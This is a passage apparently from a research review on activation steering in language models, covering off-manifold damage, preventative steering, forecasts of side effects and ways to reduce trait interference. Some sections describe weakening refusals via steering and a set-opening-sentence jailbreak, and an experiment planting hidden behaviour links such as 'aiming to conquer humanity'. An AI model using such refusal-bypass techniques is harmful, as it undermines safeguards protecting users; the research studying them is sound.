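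A stronger push can move an activation disproportionately far from the model's natural activations. Suppose those natural activations lie on a circle of radius 10, and one of them is at (10, 0). The steering vector (0, 1) is tangent to the circle there, so it is locally the right direction. A push of 1 moves the activation to (10, 1), only 0.05 units outside the circle. A push of 10 moves it to (10, 10), which is 4.1 units outside, about 80 times as far.

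Some concepts are arranged along a curve in a model's activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along a curve fitted to the activations moved the answers smoothly from one concept to its neighbours, while steering in a straight line took them far from the normal pattern. It is less clear whether a trait such as politeness has a similar shape.

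The damage must depend on how far the activation moves, or in which direction, because leaving the set of natural activations isn't enough to cause it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a steered activation almost never equals any activation that a real prompt could produce. The proof also covers small pushes, yet weak steering often leaves the text intact.

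Xu and colleagues expressed the off-manifold account as an equation. They multiply the trait's straight-line growth by a validity factor, which shrinks as the push carries the activation away from the manifold. In a simplified version, the factor is 1/(1 + a²/4), where a is the steering strength. At strengths of 1, 2 and 4, the factor is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If the trait would otherwise grow by 1 unit per unit of strength, its level at those strengths is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, so it rises and then falls in an inverted U.

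The full equations matched the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings, where 1 is a perfect fit. This fit is weak evidence about the cause because the equations have several adjustable parameters, with separate ones for positive and negative pushes, and many other smooth curves could fit equally well. Xu and colleagues assumed that the manifold exists and did not measure distances from it.

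### Moving activations back

A better test is to return steered activations to the normal range and see whether the text improves. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, did this with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. They collected a billion activations from a middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web text, mixed them with random noise, and trained the network to remove the noise. The network thereby learned what natural activations look like. They then used it to correct steering in four steps:

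1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Mix the result with an equal share of random noise, which blurs its details, including unnatural ones.
3. Have the network remove the noise in 20 small steps, each of which moves the activation toward natural ones.
4. Let the language model continue from the corrected activation.

Luo and colleagues tried this in an 8B Llama model with 500 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features and with vectors for three persona traits. At equal fluency, the corrected answers expressed the feature or trait more strongly. For example, the "evil" vector gave the same fluency at strength 3 with correction as at strength 2 without it. That fluency score was only 34 out of 100, so the correction reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

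The correction seems to do more than undo part of the push. A weaker push gives more fluency but less of the trait, whereas corrected answers had more of the trait than uncorrected answers of the same fluency. In a 1B model steered toward positive sentiment, better-trained correction networks also gave better results, which would be hard to explain if any kind of smoothing were enough. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation, which is where the off-manifold account predicts the most damage.

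This is the best evidence for the account, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The correction network for the 8B model was imperfect. Its samples scored 5.93 on a measure of distance from real activations, while two sets of real activations scored 2.60. Some of the remaining damage could therefore come from poor correction, and some from a different mechanism. The length of the push also can't explain all the damage, because Gemma-3-4B, in the calibration described earlier, became incoherent after pushes no more than about 6% as long as an activation.

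A new model design provides similar but weaker evidence. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes layers that keep only the strongest features and can discard unusual components. Under steering, a model with these layers lost fluency more slowly than a standard model, and its concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the standard model. But the two models differ in more than how they handle unusual activations, and the paper presents the off-manifold explanation only as a possibility.

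### Damage without unfamiliar activations

Part of the curve may have a simpler cause. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a toy model that converts an activation directly into scores for the next token. The model has no later layers for an unfamiliar activation to disrupt, but the probability of most tokens still rises to a peak and then falls as the steering strength increases.

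This happens because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose three possible next words start with scores of 4, 2 and 0, and each unit of steering strength adds 0, 1 and 2 points to them, respectively.

| Strength | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

Steering favours the second word over the first, so the second word's probability initially rises. But as steering gets stronger, the third word gains faster and eventually takes nearly all the probability. The model would then repeat that word whatever the prompt. At a moderate strength, several words related to the trait are likely, so the text can still vary. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that tests on eleven language models support their predictions.

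Both mechanisms could operate in the same model, and the experiments so far do not show how much each contributes. Real models have many later layers, so a toy model without them cannot rule out the off-manifold account. The toy model does show that repetition and an inverted U are not enough to establish that account.

If strong steering toward one trait changes another, the two traits may still be unconnected in the unsteered model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that common interventions often produce unnatural activations. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the unusual part, but others trigger pathways that ordinary text leaves inactive, which could change the second trait. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the harmless and harmful cases are hard to tell apart because nobody knows the correct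 mechanism in a real network.

### Steering during training

In preventative steering, the researcher adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so the model's activations aren't pushed while people use it. Simple arithmetic shows how pushing a model toward hallucination during training could make it hallucinate less later.

Suppose the fine-tuning examples are easiest to reproduce when the activation is 3 units higher along the hallucination vector. In ordinary fine-tuning, the parameters change until the model produces those 3 units itself, and the change remains after training. If the researcher adds the 3 units during training, reducing the training error no longer requires that change. Once the researcher removes the vector, the activation returns to its original level along it. The model can still learn other things from the examples, such as the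 facts they contain.

In a follow-up to the original work on this method, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts that postdate its training data, with 20 question-and-answer versions of each. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%. Teaching a model new facts can increase hallucination, because it learns to state things that its earlier training did not support. The researchers then reduced hallucination to its original level, about 20 on a 100-point scale, in two ways, both of which applied the vector at every layer.

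| Method | Strength | Accuracy on new facts | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 93% | Point of comparison |
| Steering away from hallucination at run time | 2.0 | 37% | Substantial loss |
| Steering toward hallucination during training | 1.25 | 79% | Little or no loss |

The comparison is fair even though the steering strengths differ, because both methods brought hallucination to the same level. Preventative steering kept far more of the new knowledge, but its loss of 14 percentage points is still considerable. Run-time steering may have suppressed the new facts along with the invented ones, because both differ from what the model originally learned. The loss on MMLU suggests that run-time steering also damaged the model more generally.

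The researchers also tried preventative steering with training data that did not encourage the unwanted traits, using correct medical answers and answers the model had written itself. MMLU scores barely changed, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero. This fall follows from the arithmetic above. If the examples call for no change and the researcher adds 3 units, the parameters must learn to subtract 3, so removing the vector leaves the reading below its starting level. Preventative steering can therefore change a trait even when the data posed no risk. These results come from a single 7B model, and how well the method works in larger models is uncertain.

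### Why reasoning scores barely changed

The losses in Bas and Novak's study seem to conflict with the SteeringSafety benchmark, where reasoning scores moved by less than 2 points on average. Both studies steered Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference cannot come from the choice of model. The studies did differ in how strongly they steered it and in what they asked it to write.

SteeringSafety's standard setting capped how far steering could shift the model's predictions, whereas Bas and Novak describe no such limit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, where strengths of 1 and −1 lowered MMLU accuracy by only a couple of percentage points, but large strengths degraded open-ended text.

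Studies that filter out poor text use different standards. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers Llama-3.2-3B, kept settings with an average coherence above 2.5 out of 5, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues required 4 out of 5 for fluency. A stricter filter is likely to make the loss of ability look smaller.

Answer length also matters, and the answers in SteeringSafety's reasoning tests were at most 64 tokens long. Suppose steering gives each token a 1% chance of sending the answer permanently off course. A one-token answer then fails 1% of the time, a 64-token answer 47%, and a 200-token answer 87%. Steering can also make answers longer, which adds to the risk. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering toward compassion increased the average answer from about 360 tokens to about 1,000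 at high strengths.

Automatic tests can miss the early stages of a breakdown even when the model writes full answers. *Steering at the Source* found that scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions such as a word limit, did not reveal the first losses of coherence in Qwen2.5-7B. An answer can follow such instructions and still make little sense.

But steering can also lower scores on multiple-choice tests. MMLU scores fell under run-time steering at a strength of 2.0, so the small change in reasoning scores is believable only for mild steering and short answers.

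## Can side effects be predicted before steering?

Ong and colleagues needed so many steered answers to measure side effects that few developers could do the same for every new steering vector. With a forecast made before steering, they could at least choose which behaviours to test first. The usual method is to compute the cosine similarity between two steering vectors and predict a side effect with the same sign as the cosine, or no side effect if it is near zero.

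### How well cosine similarity predicts

To test this method, Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time and fitted a straight line relating cosine to side effect for the remaining pairs. They used the line to predict the side effects involving the omitted behaviour. Cosine explained 6% of the variance in side effects for Gemma-3-4B, 1% for Gemma-3-12B and 19% for Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried whitening, which rescales the activation space so that directions in which ordinary activations vary widely count for less. Whitening raised the figure to 22% and 23% for the two Gemma models but lowered it to about 17% for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which version to use.

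The cosine between two steering vectors also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents a method for steering several attributes at once, reports that vectors for the same two attributes can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

Cosines between trait vectors may not predict side effects equally well in every setting, even when their pattern is stable across models. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), the cosines among vectors for the Big Five traits followed nearly the same pattern in four models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. A linear account of steering clearly helped predict the effects of single traits in Llama-3.1-8B. It missed some effects of combining traits in Qwen3.5-9B, though combined traits are a harder test.

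Cosine similarity sometimes predicts a side effect correctly. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering toward nervousness also made answers more careless, as expected from the positive correlation between the two traits. The side effect was 18% as large as the change in nervousness. But this is only one pair of traits, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of getting the direction right.

### Effects that reverse

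Steering a model towards one trait can strengthen a second trait, while steering towards the second weakens the first. Cosine similarity can't predict this difference because it is symmetric. Ong and colleagues found 39 such pairs of behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen2.5-7B. These made up 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other.

In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps thorough answers include doubts, while answers full of doubts cover less of the subject. These reversals are unlikely to be due to chance, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts at random, both effects kept their signs in both halves for at least 95% of the pairs.

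Extending the earlier example of two perpendicular vectors shows how a reversal can arise. Traits A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The later layers again turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), and now also turn (0, 1) into (−0.3, 1). The level of A in the answer rises and falls with the first entry, and the level of B with the second.

| Push | At the steered layer | At the later layer | Side effect |
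|---|---|---|---|
| 2 toward A | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | B rises by 1 |
| 2 toward B | (0, 2) | (−0.6, 2) | A falls by 0.6 |

Cosine predicts no side effect in either case.

Asymmetry explains only part of cosine's poor performance. When two traits affect each other with opposite signs, a symmetric measure gets one of the two signs right, so an ideal symmetric measure could get 87% to 91% of the signs right among pairs with significant effects both ways. Cosine also misses side effects that are equal in both directions. If the later layers in the example turned (0, 1) into (0.5, 1), a push of 2 toward either trait would raise the other by 1, but the cosine at the steered layer would still be zero.

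### Similarity to the refusal direction

Researchers often compute the cosine between a new steering vector and the refusal direction as a safety check. Ong and colleagues did not find the relationship this check assumes, that vectors pointing away from refusal make the model refuse less. Across about fifty vectors per model, the correlation between this cosine and the measured change in refusal was −0.22 in Gemma-3-4B, −0.13 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B. The 95% intervals are wide, but they exclude any positive correlation above 0.19. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that a vector is safe.

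Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They steered Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models of 3B to 32B parameters toward traits such as sycophancy and openness. They then sent the models harmful requests and told them to begin the answer with a set sentence, a simple way to get around refusals. For each vector, they measured how quickly the attack success rate changed with steering strength. The vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in this rate of change in five of the six models, but 2% in Qwen2.5-3B.

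The disagreement may come from what the two groups tested. Li and colleagues measured successful attacks on harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused everyday and borderline ones. Li and colleagues also seem to have had only about nine vectors per model, judging from their reported correlation and p-value for Qwen2.5-3B, and a strong relationship among so few may not hold across fifty. Neither group varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear when the refusal cosine is informative.

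Even where the cosine predicted well, overlap with the refusal direction explained only part of the effect. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector, the average change in attack success shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may involve several directions, of which they removed only one, or that later layers may recreate the refusal component from the rest of the vector. The second possibility occurs in the two-trait example, where a push with no component along B gains one later.

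In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created links between behaviours. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training alone, the model showed little or no sign of either behaviour.

Hahm and colleagues then added a steering vector for one of each character's two behaviours, such as the rubber-duck style, and checked whether the other behaviour appeared. The table gives the highest share of answers showing the other behaviour across the layers and steering strengths they tried.

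| Character | Steered behaviour | Measured behaviour | Original vector | Measured behaviour's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | Rubber-duck style | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

The small differences between the last two columns mean little, because each percentage is the best of many settings and probably comes from only ten answers. But the second behaviour never appeared without steering, and the original vectors did not produce it in a model that had not been given the documents. Making the two vectors perpendicular did not prevent the side effect. Because the link was artificial, the experiment shows that this side effect can happen, but not how often it happens with ordinary traits.

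### A forecast from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues developed a forecaster that takes account of what happens to a push after the steered layer. It needs the model's internals and a collection of its ordinary answers, but no steered text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model. Record the activations at the steered layer and at a layer four or five layers later, and have a judge model score each answer for every behaviour.
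2. For each behaviour j, train a probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the activation at the later layer.
3. Train a linear map W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the steered layer.
4. For a new steering vector vᵢ, compute Wvᵢ, which estimates what the push will look like at the later layer. Then multiply the matching entries of Wvᵢ and rⱼ and add the products.

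The result is the forecast:

Predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

A positive number predicts an increase and a negative number predicts a decrease. Numbers further from zero predict larger changes relative to the vector's other side effects, but they are not in points on the judge's scale.

In the two-trait example, W turns the steering vector for A, (1, 0), into (1, 0.5). The probe for B is (0, 1), so the forecast for steering A is a change of 0.5 units in B per unit of push. For steering B, W gives (−0.3, 1), the probe for A is (1, 0), and the forecast is a change of −0.3 units in A per unit of push. With a push of 2, these become the changes of +1 and −0.6 in the table. The forecast effect of A on B can differ from that of B on A because the calculation uses a steering vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the measured one. It can therefore also predict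 changes in behaviours that researchers can recognise in text but have no working steering vector for.

The method assumes that a small push has a roughly proportional effect on later activations. It also assumes that W, which summarises how activations at the two layers vary together in ordinary text, describes the effect of adding a vector. On ordinary answers left out of training, W explained 88% of the variation in later activations in Gemma-3-4B, 92% in Gemma-3-12B and 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, but it may fit steered answers less well.

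### How accurate the forecasts are

Ong and colleagues tested the forecaster on behaviours whose side effects it had not seen. They limited the main test to measured behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The next table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for new steered behaviours, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
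|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | Vectors and unsteered text | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map W | Unsteered text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour | Measured side effects | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

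When the measured behaviour was new instead, the forecaster scored 0.27, 0.34 and 0.37 in the three models, compared with 0.20, 0.14 and 0.23 for cosine. It beat cosine in all six comparisons, five of them significantly. Comparing the behaviours' written definitions scored no higher than 0.10, so the names and descriptions of traits predict their side effects poorly.

The forecaster still put the effects on two measured behaviours in the right order only 58% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Copying the side effects of the most similar steered behaviour was clearly more accurate, but it only works if those side effects have already been measured. This method uses cosine similarity to find the most similar vector, so cosine similarity is more useful for choosing which measured behaviour to copy than for predicting side effects directly.

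The benefit of including the map is least certain in Gemma-3-12B. Ong and colleagues first fixed how strongly training restrained the map's weights, and the probe alone did better than the forecaster in that model. The forecaster did better after they tuned this setting on behaviours outside each test. When they scored all 67 behaviours instead of the selected ones, the probe alone was again slightly better, at 0.32 compared with the forecaster's 0.30. The forecaster's scores in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B also fell, to 0.22 and 0.27.

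Most of the error seems to come from the probes. Ong and colleagues steered the models and applied the same probes to the actual change in activations. The scores were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, so knowing the true change helped noticeably only in Gemma-3-12B. When they retrained the probes on measured side effects, the scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than the original probes extract. A probe trained on ordinary text learns which features tend to accompany a behaviour, and changing those features may not produce the behaviour.

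### Size and direction

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour alone accounts for 45% of the variance in size in Gemma-3-4B, 34% in Gemma-3-12B and 49% in Qwen2.5-7B, while the steered behaviour accounts for 8%, 15% and 5%. The direction of the side effect depends on the combination of the two behaviours.

The elaborate–terse pattern described earlier suggests why. In that pattern, each effect is a number for the steering vector multiplied by a number for the measured behaviour. If the behaviour's number is 1.2 for using examples and 0.2 for expressing empathy, a vector with a number of 0.5 changes them by +0.6 and +0.1, and a vector with −0.4 changes them by −0.48 and −0.08. Both vectors affect the use of examples much more than empathy, but in opposite directions. Calibrating the steering strengths probably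 also makes the vectors' effects more similar in size, because Ong and colleagues steered less strongly along directions that disrupted the text at lower strengths.

A simple average of how much other vectors changed each behaviour finds large side effects better than the forecaster does. Suppose a developer has time to test five behaviours for each vector. Of the five that the forecaster ranked highest, 25% to 34% were among the largest tenth of side effects. The share was 42% to 54% for the five behaviours that other vectors had changed most on average. But the average requires measured side effects from other vectors in the same model.

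The forecaster is more useful for predicting the direction of a side effect. Among the top tenth of its predictions, the sign was correct 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ordinary cosine similarity reached 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top tenth, and its differences from the forecaster are too small to be statistically reliable. The forecaster has a clearer advantage in ranking all of a vector's side effects and in covering behaviours that have no working vector.

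Its strongest predictions included only 18% to 23% of the largest measured side effects, though it gave the correct sign for at least 90% of those.

### Forecasts for individual features

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which individual sparse autoencoder features could be steered with few side effects. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) and counted how many features at a later layer changed by more than a small threshold.

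The reasoning resembles that behind Ong and colleagues' forecaster. If φ is the level of a later feature, a small push of strength a along v changes it by approximately a·⟨∇φ, v⟩, where ∇φ is the sensitivity of φ to each entry of the activation. A direction close to many others should therefore disturb many later features. Duan replaced these sensitivities with measures that take less computation, such as how closely other features' directions cluster around v, how often features are active together, and how much v directly changes the logits.

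Together, these clues predicted the number of disturbed features with a rank correlation of 0.56 in GPT-2-small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. Crowding was the most useful clue in GPT-2-small, while the direct effect on the logits was the most useful in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B. A developer could repeat the procedure in a new model but could not assume the same clue would work there.

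Duan then predicted which of the remaining features would steer cleanly and tested them on new text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features predicted to be clean disturbed 26% fewer other features, relative to their effect on the output, than those predicted to be messy. The reduction was only 4% in Gemma-2-2B, and there was no reliable difference in Pythia-70M. Each group had 25 to 30 features. Duan did not score behaviour in written answers, so it is unclear whether disturbing fewer internal features reduces visible side effects.

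Predicting whether a vector will change its own concept may be easier than predicting its side effects. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a measure of how cleanly a concept separates in the model's output space. Among concepts with at least a modest score, this measure correlated with steering success at 0.86 in a 7B Qwen model and 0.84 in an 8B Llama model. Scores from a 1.5B Qwen model also predicted success in both larger models. But a vector that strongly changes its own concept can still have many side effects.

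### Using a forecast

A forecast can help a developer decide what to test and which of several vectors to try first. In Ong and colleagues' three models, the length of Wv, the predicted push at the later layer, correlated with a vector's total side effects at 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Differences in steering strength explain part of this relationship. After accounting for them, the correlations were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the one for Gemma-3-4B was no longer clearly different from zero. A developer using Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B could reasonably start with the vector with the shortest Wv, provided it changes the intended trait enough.

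No forecast so far is accurate enough to replace testing, especially for safety. The forecaster doesn't predict how many points a score will change, and it covers only behaviours on the developer's list. Its probes also learn from the same judge model that scored the measured side effects, so the forecaster partly predicts that judge's mistakes.

Hidden links between behaviours are especially hard to detect with a probe trained on unsteered text. Before steering or further training, Hahm and colleagues' model never urged users to drop their friends, so its answers would have given a probe no examples of this behaviour to learn from. Prompting the model is an easy additional check. When Hahm and colleagues asked it to show one of a character's two behaviours, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of answers.

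## Can one trait be steered without moving the others?

A developer who finds a side effect can try to remove it by changing the steering vector, or by changing where and when to apply it. Researchers have tested several remedies of this kind on open-weight models, mostly with 2B to 14B parameters. Each remedy holds some quantity fixed while the steered trait changes, usually one that is easier to compute than the other traits' scores in the model's answers. Those scores can therefore still change, and not every study has measured them.

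### Making the vectors perpendicular

Steering a model toward extraversion may also move its activation toward openness. If v is the extraversion vector and w the openness vector, both of length one, a researcher can remove the overlap by steering with v − (v·w)w. This vector is perpendicular to w, so adding it doesn't change the openness reading at that layer.

The correction weakens the steering. These two vectors have a cosine of 0.68, as mentioned earlier, so the corrected vector is only 0.73 units long, and adding it raises the reading along the original extraversion vector by 0.54 instead of 1. Raising the reading by a full unit takes a push 1.36 units long, and longer pushes tend to do more damage to the text. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the source of that cosine, making the personality vectors strictly perpendicular reduced their overlap but also made the steering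 much less effective.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B toward and away from each of the Big Five traits while the models answered an interview-style personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The effect of steering is the score when the model is steered toward a trait minus the score when it is steered away from it, so it can be at most 4 points.

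They compared the original vectors with five ways of reducing the overlap. One of the gentler ways subtracts half the overlap, and only for pairs that overlap strongly. The strictest makes all five vectors exactly perpendicular at once, so the result doesn't depend on which trait is handled first. Each cell in the table gives the change in the steered trait, followed by the largest change in any other trait, whether up or down.

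| Steered trait | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, perpendicular | Ministral-8B, original | Ministral-8B, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 3.0 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 3.1 / 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 / 2.9 | 2.9 / 2.6 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 2.4 / 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 / 3.1 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 3.3 / 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 3.1 | 2.7 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
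| Neuroticism | 3.1 / 3.1 | 3.2 / 3.1 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 1.1 |

On average, perpendicular vectors reduced the largest side effect by about 7% in Llama-3-8B and 15% in Ministral-8B. The steered traits moved about as much as before, so weaker steering can't explain the reduction. Some other trait still usually changed nearly as much as the steered one. In Ministral-8B, the perpendicular neuroticism vector had almost no effect on neuroticism but changed extraversion by 1.1 points.

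The table shows only the most affected of the other four traits, so it may leave out improvements in the remaining three. The judge may also have inflated the side effects. Bhandari and colleagues found that steering toward openness raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism, which they interpret as movement along a broader social axis. A judge with a strong halo effect would produce much the same pattern if the answers simply sounded more likeable.

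Still, we would expect this result if later layers mix the traits again. It also fits the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, in which removing the measured behaviour's direction didn't prevent the behaviour. Steering at a layer where the vectors are perpendicular doesn't avoid the problem either. According to *ORBIT*, the choice of layer only determines which pattern of interference the model gets.

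Bhandari and colleagues also report a loss of fluency. When they steered Llama-3-8B toward openness, fluency was about 4.4 with perpendicular vectors, compared with 5.0 in the group's earlier paper. But fluency was even lower, at 4.1, with a correction that only partly reduced the overlap, so the loss may come from some other difference between the two papers.

### Steering two traits at once

A developer may want to push two overlapping traits in different directions, for example to make a chatbot less sycophantic while keeping it warm. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B. The table gives the scores for both traits in percent.

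| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Toward warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, separate coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, coordinates set to fixed values | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The last three rows have the same sycophancy score, so their warmth scores are directly comparable. The new methods recovered about 40% of the warmth that ordinary addition lost. But warmth was still about 19 points below its unsteered level, even though the researchers were pushing it upward. They attribute part of the remaining loss to an inherent connection between the two traits.

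One method treats each activation as a weighted sum of trait vectors. Suppose the sycophancy vector is (1, 0) and the warmth vector is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2.2, 1.6) is 1 unit of sycophancy plus 2 units of warmth. To lower sycophancy from 1 to −1, the researcher keeps the 2 units of warmth and gets (0.2, 1.6).

The warmth coordinate has stayed at 2, but the reading along the warmth vector has dropped from 2.6 to 1.4. The push is (−2, 0), the same as in ordinary steering against sycophancy. For a single trait, the new coordinates don't change the direction of the push, so they can't remove its side effects. They are more useful for setting two traits to chosen levels, because adjusting one coordinate doesn't undo a change to the other.

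*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) combines traits differently, by training each new vector on activations that the previous vectors have already shifted, so that the new vector can account for their effects. The researchers report independent control of the Big Five traits, and their training makes the vectors nearly perpendicular. Given Bhandari and colleagues' results, nearly perpendicular vectors alone are weak evidence that the traits behave independently. The researchers say they still need to test the method on models with 70B parameters or more.

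Separating two traits matters most when one of them is desirable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between giving in to an unsupported objection and changing an answer for a good reason. Steering a model against the first may also reduce the second, making the model stubborn. The researchers tried making the steering directions for these two behaviors perpendicular, but only on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and they don't present this as a full remedy.

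Correcting a side effect with a second intervention can also weaken the original effect. For example, when Cho and colleagues tried to repair the side effects of prompting for a style, they restored expertise but reduced conciseness.

### Choosing the least damaging push

Perpendicular vectors protect only the traits on a researcher's list. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect everything the model represents, without naming it. They look for the steered activation x that minimises

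Damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here h is the original activation and Σ is a matrix that sets the penalty for moving in each direction. The steered activation is the one with the least damage among those that have the same length as h and a chosen cosine with the trait's direction.

If f is the direction of some other feature, the push changes the reading along f by f·(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all other features gives the damage formula, where the entry of Σ in row i and column j is the average product of entries i and j of the feature directions. Nobody can list all the features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ by averaging the products of entries i and j over many activations from ordinary text. A push therefore counts as more damaging in directions where activations are usually large.

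A two-dimensional case shows how this helps. It ignores the condition on length. Suppose the trait lies along the first axis, 80% of the other features point along (1, 1) and 20% point along (1, −1). Averaging the products of their entries gives

Σ = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]]

The trait requires a move of 1 along the first axis, but the researcher can choose any move y along the second. The damage is then 1 + 1.2y + y². An ordinary push of (1, 0) causes damage of 1. The least damaging push is (1, −0.6), which causes damage of 0.64. Its second entry partly cancels the effect on the more common features, but no choice of y brings the damage to zero.

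The push with the lower average changes the reading along (1, 1) by 0.4 instead of 1, but it also increases the change along (1, −1) from 1 to 1.6. If the less common features matter for safety, this push could do more harm than the other. A feature that seldom appears in ordinary text would have little influence on Σ. Nguyen and colleagues allow some features to be given extra weight, but a developer would have to know which ones to protect.

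They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-14B, the damage had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker support for the formula than it sounds, because the data points came from two steering methods at various strengths. Stronger steering raises the damage and lowers accuracy, so a simpler measure, such as the length of the push, might have correlated with accuracy just as strongly.

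At equal steering success, the method kept accuracy up to 20% higher than ordinary addition. The weights in Σ are probably not the main reason. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a plain rotation, which ignores Σ and turns the activation toward the trait's direction without changing its length. The next table compares the two, in percentages averaged over all steering strengths.

| Model | Steering success, plain rotation | Steering success, weighted | Accuracy, plain rotation | Accuracy, weighted |
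|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

Accuracy differs by about 0.3 points at most, and each benchmark has only 100 questions. Most of the advantage over addition therefore seems to come from rotating the activation instead of lengthening it. The weighted method slows the model by no more than 4%, so a developer loses little by trying it. But these accuracy tests measure only abilities, so traits such as sycophancy or warmth could still change.

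### Filtering out disruptive settings

A developer can also keep the vector but reject the layers and strengths at which it changes the model's next-token probabilities too much. Siu and colleagues do this in the standard setting of SteeringSafety, using KL divergence to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. KL divergence is the average, over all possible next tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the first set of probabilities.

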